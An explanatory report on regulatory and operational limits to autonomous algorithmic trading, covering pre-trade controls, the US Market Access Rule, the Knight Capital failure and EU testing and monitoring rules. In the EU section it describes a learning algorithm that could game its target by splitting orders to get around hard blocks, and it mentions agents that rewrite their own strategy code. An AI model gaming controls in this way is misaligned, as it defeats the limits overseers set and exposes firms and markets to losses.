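# Regulatory and operational barriers to fully autonomous algorithmic trading

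## How automated trading works and where people remain in it

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. A program might spread a pension fund's purchase over an afternoon or update a dealer's quotes many times a second. The term has recently come to include orders from AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and take actions towards a goal. Banks, investment funds, specialist trading firms and some private investors all use algorithmic trading.

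Many of these systems place orders without a person approving each one, but they run within limits that people set, and a firm or person is responsible for what they do. A fully autonomous system would choose, place and manage orders, and might revise its own strategy, with no person approving the steps. In regulated markets, some constraints forbid a degree of autonomy outright, some only make it expensive, and others don't restrict the system but determine who is responsible for its actions.

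### The path of one order

Suppose a fund runs a model that ranks shares by how cheap they look against company earnings. One morning, a company whose shares the fund does not hold moves to the top of the ranking. This change is a signal, which the fund's strategy, a set of trading rules, turns into an instruction to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day. At some funds, a portfolio manager reads the instruction and releases it. At others, it proceeds without this step, and people have already done their part by choosing the model, testing it and deciding how much money it could commit.

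Buying 100,000 shares at once would be a bad idea because of how the order book works. For each stock, an exchange keeps a list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), ranked by price and usually, at the same price, by time of arrival. If the cheapest sellers want $50.00 for 400 shares and the next cheapest want $50.01 for 600, someone who buys 1,000 shares at once pays an average of $50.006, barely more than the lowest price. Someone who buys 100,000 at once uses up those offers and has to keep paying more to fill the order, however high the remaining asks are. Mistaken orders are dangerous for the same reason, since a machine can use up all the offers on one side of a book before anyone notices.

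The fund therefore uses an execution algorithm, which splits the large "parent" order into small "child" orders and sends them to the market over the day. At 500 shares each, there are 200 child orders, or roughly one every two minutes of an American trading session.

To reach an exchange, the child orders need market access, which is the ability to send orders there directly or through a broker that is a member. Our fund is probably not a member, so it can either hand the whole parent order to a broker, whose algorithm slices it, or send the child orders itself through the broker's connection. In both cases the broker checks the orders. *How Online Stock Trading Works*, by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, describes the equivalent step for a private customer. The brokerage reviews the order against its legal obligations and its own policies,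 then works out how best to execute it. FINRA (2025) noted that all of this is usually automated, so a person at the broker may never see the order unless a check stops it.

From there, the broker can fill the order from its own holdings or send it to an exchange, a wholesale dealer, or an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being an exchange). At an exchange, software pairs the order with an opposite one according to fixed priorities. Exchange staff do not approve trades, but they can halt trading and, under narrow published rules, cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices.

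The last stage is clearing and settlement. According to DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, a clearing house in the United States steps in between the two sides and takes on responsibility for completing the trade. It works out what each firm owes after offsetting its trades, then a central depository moves the shares and the firms' banks move the cash. For American shares, this now happens one business day after the trade. That leaves time for someone to notice an error, but by then the fund already owes the money, so it usually sells the shares again at whatever price the market offers.

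This trading takes place on a rules-based market, meaning an exchange or other regulated venue whose members must follow published trading rules and financial law. The *Regulation Impact Statement* (2013) from Australia's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains that trading there runs through market participants, who place orders for clients or for themselves. They must hold a financial services licence and follow the market operator's rules. These requirements matter more for an autonomous system than any technical hurdle, because a program holds no licence and its orders therefore reach the order book under the name of a licensed firm.

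### Checks that can stop an order

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can stop an order before it reaches the market. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, lists five types that firms trading by algorithm should normally have. In ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance and not itself binding, they are:

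- price collars, which reject an order priced too far from the current market
- a maximum value for an order, in money
- a maximum volume, in shares or contracts
- a cap on the number of messages (new orders, changes and cancellations) that a system may send
- a throttle, which cuts in when a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times.

Some of these checks are hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Others are soft blocks, warnings that a trader can override. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as retyping the order details. A check that the trading desk can override on its own authority is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one.

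It also matters whether the check covers only child orders or the parent order too. If the fund's broker caps each order at 1,000 shares and a fault sends the execution algorithm into a loop, every 500-share child order will pass, even long after the fund has its 100,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well, and to keep a running total of its child orders.

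Once orders have gone out, a kill function can cancel all of a firm's or an algorithm's open orders at once. ASIC's definition is somewhat wider. Global Trading's *Australia considers mandating kill switches for AI algo development* quotes it as including controls to "suspend, limit, prohibit or cancel trading messages". Neither version undoes a completed trade. A kill function limits how long a fault lasts, and its value depends on how fast a person or a monitoring program notices the fault.

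### A scale of autonomy

Trading systems differ in what people do while the system runs. The most cautious arrangement is human approval, in which a person must consent to a particular order or strategy change before it takes effect. The software proposes a trade, and a trader reads and approves it. ESMA observes that many firms still rely on human intervention to control the process, such as requiring a trader to authorise one or several orders before they leave the firm.

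A rule or company policy that requires "human approval" means little unless it specifies which order a person must approve. With an ordinary execution algorithm, someone at the fund may well have approved the parent order to buy 100,000 shares, but nobody approves each child order, its price or its timing. A person only sets limits on the child orders and monitors the result. The same trading can therefore be accurately described as human-approved or as human-monitored, depending on whether the description refers to the parent order or the child orders.

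At the next level of automation, which includes high-frequency trading, people set the limits and monitor the system while it does the rest. The term "high-frequency trading" has no precise legal meaning, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) points out, but people generally use it for algorithmic trading that places orders within tiny fractions of a second. Staff at the American securities regulator, the SEC (2014), distinguished it from execution algorithms. People cannot approve each order at these speeds, so a high-frequency program comes close to full autonomy while it runs. They still choose the strategy, set the limits and can switch the program off.

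With more automation, a person only reviews the trades afterwards. For example, a private investor might leave a program running during working hours and check the account in the evening. An EU investment firm that trades by algorithm is not allowed to work this way, because it must monitor its algorithms in real time. ESMA explains that both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must do this monitoring.

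At the highest level of automation, the system revises its own strategy. This is a bigger step than the earlier ones, because at those levels the system trades only with a strategy that people have tested. Machine learning already blurs this distinction, since a model retrained every week on new prices may behave differently afterwards even if nobody has changed its code. European rules require a new test after a material change, meaning one large enough to alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider a new test. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

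AI agents can fall anywhere on this scale. Agentic trading is trading through an AI agent connected to a live account, and the same agent can ask permission for every order or run unattended, depending on what its owner and broker allow. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, most of them on such agents and their components. It describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, consults a memory of past decisions, reasons towards a trade, places it and learns from the outcome. Some systems also change their own strategy code or their procedures for updating themselves, which the survey calls structural self-evolution. An agent's behaviour can also drift without any change to its code, because it acts on what it has stored in memory. A testing rule based on software changes might not catch that drift.

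These research systems may be less autonomous than they seem. Xia and colleagues counted 80 that produced tradable actions and were tested with feedback from the results, but a backtest, which replays past prices, was enough to qualify. Only 47 of the 80 reported trading costs explicitly. Designers can give an agent full autonomy in a backtest because no broker can refuse its orders and no money is at risk.

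### How much trading is automated

When Australia's market regulator, ASIC, opened a consultation on its rules for trading systems in August 2025, it estimated that algorithms account for about 85% of all trading in listed Australian shares (ASIC, 2025). The figure was about 94% for futures on the country's main share index and 46% for futures on three-year government bonds, so the share varies considerably by product even within one country.

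Figures for other markets are lower or less recent. In India, Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that algorithms account for over half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, with private investors' use of them still in single digits. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), found that the automated share of trading in livestock futures rose from 45.8% to 59.5% between consecutive two-year periods, and in base metals futures from 56.9% to 70.0%. These figures end in 2018 and probably understate the present level.

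Institutional investors appear to use algorithms less. According to the research firm Coalition Greenwich, their trading desks were sending nearly 40% of their flow through algorithms going into 2026. This does not necessarily conflict with Australia's market-wide figure of 85%, which also includes firms that trade on their own account. ESMA considers algorithmic trading very likely among those firms.

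None of these percentages measures trading without human approval. Under European law, for example, an order counts as algorithmic if a computer set its price, even if a trader then authorised it. The share of orders that no person approved must therefore be smaller than the reported percentage, but it is hard to know by how much. Still, in a market such as Australian index futures, where 94% of trading is algorithmic and the fastest firms reprice in fractions of a second, people can individually approve only a small share of orders. The open question in such markets is who sets the limits on trading and who monitors it.

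### Duty, blame and caution

People remain in automated trading for different reasons, some of which would still apply if the law changed.

Legal duties require a firm to take specific steps before or during trading, such as testing the algorithm, installing the hard block and monitoring in real time. A firm that skips the test is in breach even if the algorithm then works perfectly. Regulators defend such duties by pointing to past failures. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites a CFTC study which found that high-speed trading with humans "out of the loop" has at times disrupted markets. Few of these duties mention autonomy, but they restrict it indirectly by requiring things that an unsupervised system cannot supply for itself, such as an independent risk officer.

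Responsibility for harm, by contrast, leaves the firm free to automate but determines who pays or faces prosecution when something goes wrong. ESMA says that an investment firm using a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and that no contract can transfer that accountability. A firm confident in its system could accept the risk and let it run, but its liability may be greater the less predictable the system is.

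Firms are also cautious themselves, often after a loss of their own or a competitor's. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, gives a similar picture from a survey of firms. Nearly half had generative AI in production, but there were few signs that they let it act alone. This caution can fade quickly if competitors take the risk and profit.

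In practice, a single limit can reflect all of these. European law requires a firm to have a hard block on order size, but lets the firm choose the size based on its appetite for risk and the markets it trades in. If a firm caps its algorithm at $1 million an order when it could have justified $20 million, the cap exists because the law requires one, but it is $19 million lower than it could have been because the firm or its lawyers were cautious.

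## Knight Capital's loss in 2012 and the American rule on brokers' controls

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion in all. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume often rises when a market panics, so the algorithm sold faster as prices fell. The S&P 500 was down 4.35% at 2:40 and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to SEC and CFTC (2010) slides. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that lists the E-Mini, paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices then steadied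 and began to recover, although the fund manager's algorithm went on selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" for what became known as the flash crash, since bad news from Europe had unsettled the market all day.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

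Six months later the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The flash crash was one reason for the rule, but the SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the crash, because of naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, cites an estimate that such orders made up 38% of daily volume in American shares.

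The rule could not have stopped the fund manager's sale in any case, because it covers securities, not futures, and the sale was deliberate. The SEC was more worried about a program that runs out of control. In its example, an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions unnoticed for two minutes, it will send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The American rule requires any broker with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed these limits. The broker must count orders when they are sent rather than when they trade, because a fast program can build up a large exposure very quickly. It may discount orders that are unlikely to trade if it has a sound model of how often they do. It may also divide a limit between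 exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 on each, but the broker could not then move any unused amount from one exchange to another.

The broker's systems must also catch mistakes by rejecting orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Duplicates are harder to define, since a high-frequency firm may have good reason to send many similar orders. The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC either to drop the duplicate check or to let brokers apply reasonable standards based on what their customers normally do. The SEC kept the check but accepted that it could be less strict for a high-frequency firm than for a private investor. Other checks must block orders that would break trading rules, such as those sent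 during a trading halt, and keep unauthorised people off the system.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all these checks. It can use software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of its own limits would in effect be policing itself. The same applies when the customer's orders come from an AI agent. As an exception, customers that are themselves registered brokers can take over some of the regulatory checks, but not the financial ones. SEC staff said in 2014 that a customer could do this only if it was better placed to run the checks and was not trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

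Some firms wanted exchanges rather than brokers to run certain checks, arguing that every order on an exchange would then face the same test. The SEC agreed that exchanges' checks were useful but left the responsibility with the broker. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

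The rule does not require a person to approve any order. The SEC decided that financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis", so a trader's review of every order cannot replace them. Before orders are placed, people look into a customer's finances and decide how much credit it should have, and they adjust the limit when circumstances change. After a trade, surveillance staff must receive a report immediately, though they need not check it for manipulation straight away. This rule would allow a system to choose its own trades and rewrite its own strategy, as long as every order passed through the broker's checks.

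The rule also lets each broker set its own limits. The controls need only be "reasonably designed", because a broker that serves private investors does not face the same risks as one that serves high-frequency traders. A broker can therefore have every required control and still set the limits too high to be useful.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker based in Jersey City, handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, for its customers and for itself. Its router, SMARS, split parent orders into smaller child orders and sent those to the market. Most public information about the 2012 failure comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

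The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new trading program for private investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. To switch the code on, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg's child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

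Knight intended to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, so that the flag would activate only the new code. It began the installation on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

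Knight had a warning before any harm occurred. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, as SMARS processed orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

When the market opened, the eighth server started sending child orders and did not stop when the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that they were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Each child order could look unremarkable on its own. Knight had a price check that kept the limit prices of parent orders within 9.5% of the best quote. But the check did not cover these parent orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening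 auction.

The unwanted shares accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders, so nothing happened when the account exceeded its $2 million position limit. The firm also had no overall capital limit that could block orders.

Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening on a monitoring tool called PMON. But PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it also lagged and its reports became inaccurate. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the growing position came from.

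Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still present on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. The settlement refers to "millions" of orders sent to the market and 4 million executions, whereas the SEC's press release (2013) gives more than 4 million orders.

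Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors trading those shares got a better price than they otherwise would have, and others got a worse one.

### The cost of a slow reaction

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives a loss of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both the purchases and the short sales, and so grew by about $148 million a minute. If both rates were constant, a quicker reaction would have had these results:

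| What stops the orders | Time taken | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's staff, as happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| A person who reacts in ten minutes | 10 minutes | $1.48 billion | $102 million |
| An automatic limit of $100 million on positions | 41 seconds | $100 million | $6.9 million |
| An automatic limit of $2 million, as on the 33 Account | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |

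Ten minutes would be a respectable time to notice a fault, find its source and decide to shut down a system that customers rely on. Shutting down that quickly would have saved Knight more than three-quarters of its loss, but the loss would still have been about 15 times as large as with an automatic limit of $100 million.

The real rate of loss was surely not constant. The attempted fix spread the fault to more servers partway through, and a large position usually costs more per share to sell off than a small one. The first ten minutes therefore probably cost less than $102 million, and the losses under the automatic limits would have been smaller too. However, some orders already at the exchange may still trade after a limit is triggered, and a limit as low as $2 million might have stopped legitimate business on ordinary days. These corrections are far too small to remove the advantage of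 an automatic limit.

### What followed for Knight and other firms

Knight's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days. Within a week the company had raised around $400 million by selling securities convertible into shares to half a dozen investors, led by the investment bank Jefferies. In December 2012 it agreed to a takeover by Getco, another electronic trading firm, and the two combined as KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013.

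In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. It also accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost, so a similar accident was a much bigger financial threat to other brokers than a similar fine.

The SEC's rule had applied to Knight for over a year by then, but it did not prevent the loss. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, though, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

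In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing a drafting error. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders. It knew how to build a control against such losses, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

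The settlement gave other brokers a more specific idea of what the SEC expected. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised them to have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. FINRA published guidance on supervising trading algorithms in 2015, and a 2016 rule required people who design or significantly modify such algorithms to register.

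Exchanges and FINRA had already responded to the flash crash by introducing circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading after a sharp price move, and by clarifying when they would cancel mistaken trades. These measures help against a sudden fall in one stock but are a poor defence against a fault like Knight's. A circuit breaker responds to a stock's price, regardless of who is trading it, so a broker can build up a ruinous position across 154 stocks while many of them move too little to trigger a pause.

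### More oversight or better limits

The SEC's findings partly support reading Knight's accident as a failure of human oversight. In its view, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it, as could a procedure requiring someone to act on the emails. A test in 2005 would also have revealed that the counter no longer worked. However, all of these steps would have taken place before the market opened.

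Once trading had begun, more oversight would probably not have helped. People were watching from the first minutes and could see that something was wrong, but they did not know the cause, and their attempt to fix it made the problem worse. Requiring human approval of orders would not have helped either. Any trader would have approved the 212 parent orders, because they were genuine customer orders. Nobody could have approved the child orders individually, because they produced 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The most useful thing a person could have done was to disconnect SMARS without waiting for an explanation, which an automatic limit also does.

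The flash crash gives some support to the same view. The automatic pause came just before prices steadied, and the people involved could hardly have agreed on one in time. But the pause lasted only five seconds, and the recovery also depended on buyers returning, which they might have done without the pause.

Automatic limits also have weaknesses. They stop orders that are too large, too numerous or too far from the market price, and Knight's fault was so crude that it would almost certainly have hit a sensible limit on the firm's total position. A system that made poor decisions in ordinary sizes could lose money for weeks without reaching a limit. Limits can also block legitimate orders, which loses the broker business and annoys its customers, so its staff will be tempted to set the limits high or override them. The Knight case is therefore a strong argument for automatic limits while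 a system is trading, and for human effort in testing the system and choosing the limits beforehand, but it gives little support to having a person approve each trade.

### Enforcement and the rule in 2026

Brokers can be tempted to set limits too high. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a 2026 case in which the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined the broker for breaking the Market Access Rule. TD Securities had a control that compared the size of each order with the stock's average daily volume over 20 days, but had set the limit at 500%. In a stock that trades 1 million shares a day, the control would have stopped only orders above 5 million shares. The firm later reduced the limit to 30%, or 300,000 shares in the same example.

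Its price check was also loose. For shares above $50, it allowed orders up to 5% away from the market price during normal hours, while the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. Until July 2025, the firm had no proper system for recording and reviewing when traders overrode soft blocks. Without such reviews, management cannot easily tell whether soft blocks prevent mistakes or traders simply click through them.

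FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm's predecessor had already settled with four self-regulatory organisations in September 2023 over the same volume control and the same lack of review. It had told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, which was not true. The fine this time was $85,000, or $225,000 together with a similar matter. Fines this small are unlikely to change a large broker's behaviour by themselves, though the censure and the scrutiny that comes with a repeat offence may matter more.

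The SEC has proposed only a technical change to the Market Access Rule. In June 2026 it proposed to abolish Rule 611, which requires exchanges to have procedures against trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, and to amend other rules, including the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2026). Morrison Foerster (2026) describe this as a conforming amendment, needed because the Market Access Rule refers to Rule 611. The reference is in an exemption for brokers that route orders from one exchange to another so that the first exchange can comply with Rule 611. These brokers are exempt from most of the Market Access Rule, but they must still check for erroneous orders.

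Abolishing Rule 611 could have a larger indirect effect. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) points out that brokers might disconnect from some of the smaller exchanges and reach them through other brokers. More orders would then pass through the controls of a broker that does not know the original customer. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that changes to Regulation NMS, which includes Rule 611, could come in early 2027. The requirements for credit limits, exclusive control and the chief executive's certificate would remain.

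## The European Union's rules on testing, limiting and stopping algorithms

The European Union regulates the trading algorithm itself, including how a firm tests it, who approves changes to it and who monitors its trading. It also requires checks on orders similar to those in the American Market Access Rule, which applies where orders leave a broker and does not cover how anyone builds or changes the program behind them.

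These rules come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, which dates from 2014. Article 17, *Algorithmic trading*, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have controls suited to its business. These controls must keep its systems resilient, subject them to limits, and prevent mistaken orders and other faults that could disrupt the market. The practical detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), a binding technical standard usually called RTS 6.

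ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 sets out how national regulators, which do the day-to-day supervision, should apply both. ESMA says the briefing is non-binding, and a firm that departs from it does not have to explain why. But ESMA encourages regulators to use it in their inspections, so firms have good reason to follow it. The briefing draws on ESMA's 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which was prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022.

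### When an order counts as algorithmic

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after it is submitted. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

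Suppose a program alerts a trader that a share looks cheap. If the trader decides to buy 10,000 shares at €20 and types in the order, this is not algorithmic trading. It becomes algorithmic trading if the program fills in the price and quantity and the trader only clicks to send the order. It is also algorithmic trading if the trader makes the whole investment decision but gives the order to an execution algorithm, because that algorithm chooses the timing.

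ESMA expects some firms to argue that a trader's authorisation takes their orders outside the definition. It rejects this argument because a computer has still determined part of the order, and that is the source of the risk. In its view, an order falls outside the definition only if a person has set every parameter. This reading leaves the words "limited or no human intervention" with little meaning, and a firm could challenge it in court. It still makes sense as a way of controlling risk, since a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day may well approve a bad one without checking it properly.

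A firm therefore gains almost nothing under these rules by having a person approve its orders. RTS 6 makes one narrow exception, exempting an algorithm from the testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people execute the orders by hand. A firm that wants automated execution has to meet the full requirements with or without an approver, so it may decide that the approver is an unnecessary cost.

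### Tests before deployment and every year

Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A conformance test checks that the algorithm interacts properly with the trading venue's order-matching system and handles the venue's data correctly. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the deployment. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, its orders, and the number of instruments and venues it trades.

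A substantial update to an algorithm needs new tests and a new authorisation. Someone chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live systems before it happens. The firm must record what the change was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

These rules would have helped Knight Capital in 2005, when it moved Power Peg's counter without retesting. They might not have caught the mistake of July 2012, when a technician missed one of the eight servers that needed new code. Knight's installation plan was sound, so a reviewer could have approved it without preventing the mistake.

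The firm must also validate its algorithms, governance and overall compliance once a year. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit (if the firm has one) checks it, and senior management approves it. As part of the validation, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

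ESMA wants the assessment to state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6. This makes omissions easy to spot, but it could encourage firms merely to list their controls, as Knight's compliance department did. How well the assessment works depends largely on whether regulators read the reports critically. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. It planned to focus particularly on AI and on how firms decide when an algorithm needs a new test.

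### Limits on orders

While an algorithm trades, its orders must pass the five pre-trade controls, including price collars and the throttle on repeated executions. A firm cannot rely solely on the exchange's own controls. As in the United States, each order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it.

The throttle is unusual because it requires a person to act. Once it has shut a trading system off, RTS 6 requires the system to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An autonomous system could therefore trade unaided until the throttle shut it off, but it could not lawfully restart itself.

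Hard blocks are compulsory. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds, so that the trader gets a warning before an order reaches the hard limit. A firm may override a hard block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

As in the United States, firms choose their own limits, but ESMA expects them to record their reasons, support them with data and count how often each control stops an order. A firm would struggle to justify a volume limit as loose as TD Securities' if its records showed that the limit had never stopped an order.

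Even a well-chosen limit does little good if it applies to the wrong order. Suppose a firm caps every order at €5 million. A client wants to sell 40,000 shares at €50 each, €2 million in total, and the firm's execution algorithm splits the sale into child orders of 1,000 shares, or €50,000 per order.

The trader mistakenly enters 400,000 shares instead of 40,000. The parent order is now worth €20 million, four times the limit, but the algorithm splits it into 400 child orders of €50,000. If the firm checks only child orders, all 400 will pass, since each is worth 1% of the limit. A check on the parent order would stop the sale before it began.

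Now suppose the trader enters the right number, but a fault makes the algorithm ignore completed sales and keep sending child orders. The parent order and every child order are within the limit. To stop this, the firm needs a running total that blocks the 41st child order, because the first 40 cover the client's 40,000 shares. Without that total, a throttle set at 200 repetitions would let the algorithm sell 200,000 shares for €10 million, five times what the client wanted and twice the firm's limit.

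A trader can also get around all three checks on purpose. After a hard block stops the €20 million order, the trader could enter it again as five parent orders of €4 million each.

| Fault | Limit on each child order | Limit on each parent order | Running total for each parent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader enters 400,000 shares instead of 40,000 | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Algorithm keeps selling after 40,000 shares | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
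| Trader splits a blocked order into five | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

ESMA says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. In this example, preventing that would require a limit on the trader's total orders over a period. RTS 6 requires limits on the exposure of individual traders, clients, desks or the whole firm "where appropriate", which leaves firms some room to do without them.

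A learning algorithm might split orders in this way without anyone intending it. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns about specification gaming, in which an algorithm meets its target by exploiting a gap in how designers defined that target. If the target is to complete sales quickly, and large orders are rejected while small ones trade, the algorithm could learn to send small ones.

### The kill function and real-time monitoring

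A firm's kill function must work immediately at every venue where the firm trades. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able, at any time, to reach someone who does. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, which requires a plan for the positions the algorithm leaves behind. If an algorithm is buying shares and selling futures to offset the risk, cancelling its open orders partway through could leave the firm with one position but not the other.

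A firm could have software trigger the kill function, but it cannot leave real-time monitoring to software alone, because the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both take part. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk is not independent enough to serve as the risk function, and an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader. RTS 6 allows an outside company to do this monitoring.

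Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and staff must respond in good time. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown at their average rate, they would have stood at around $12 million when an alert reached its staff after five seconds.

The monitoring requirement is probably a heavier burden on an autonomous system than any limit on orders, because the firm must pay people to watch the system no matter how reliable it is. If an algorithm trades 24 hours a day, five days a week, each monitoring post needs three people working 40 hours a week, and the two posts together need six, before allowing for holidays and illness. One team can watch many algorithms, so the cost matters less to a large trading firm than to a small one that hopes to run a single autonomous strategy.

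### Algorithms from outside suppliers

A firm stays responsible for an algorithm that it buys or rents, because European financial regulators may have little power over the supplier. The supplier may be a software company without a financial licence, or may be based outside the EU. If responsibility moved to the supplier, a firm could avoid supervision of its trading by signing a contract.

ESMA expects the firm to understand how its supplier designed and tested the algorithm, and to have access to the test records. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent, and it should help set the pre-trade limits rather than accept the supplier's choices. A contract can commit the supplier to technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself.

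The same approach applies to direct electronic access, where a client sends orders to a venue using a member firm's trading code. The member must run its own controls on these orders, separate from the client's, and only the member may change the limits. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the member alone is responsible for compliance. An unlicensed company with an autonomous system could therefore trade through a member, but only if the member was willing to take responsibility for the system's compliance.

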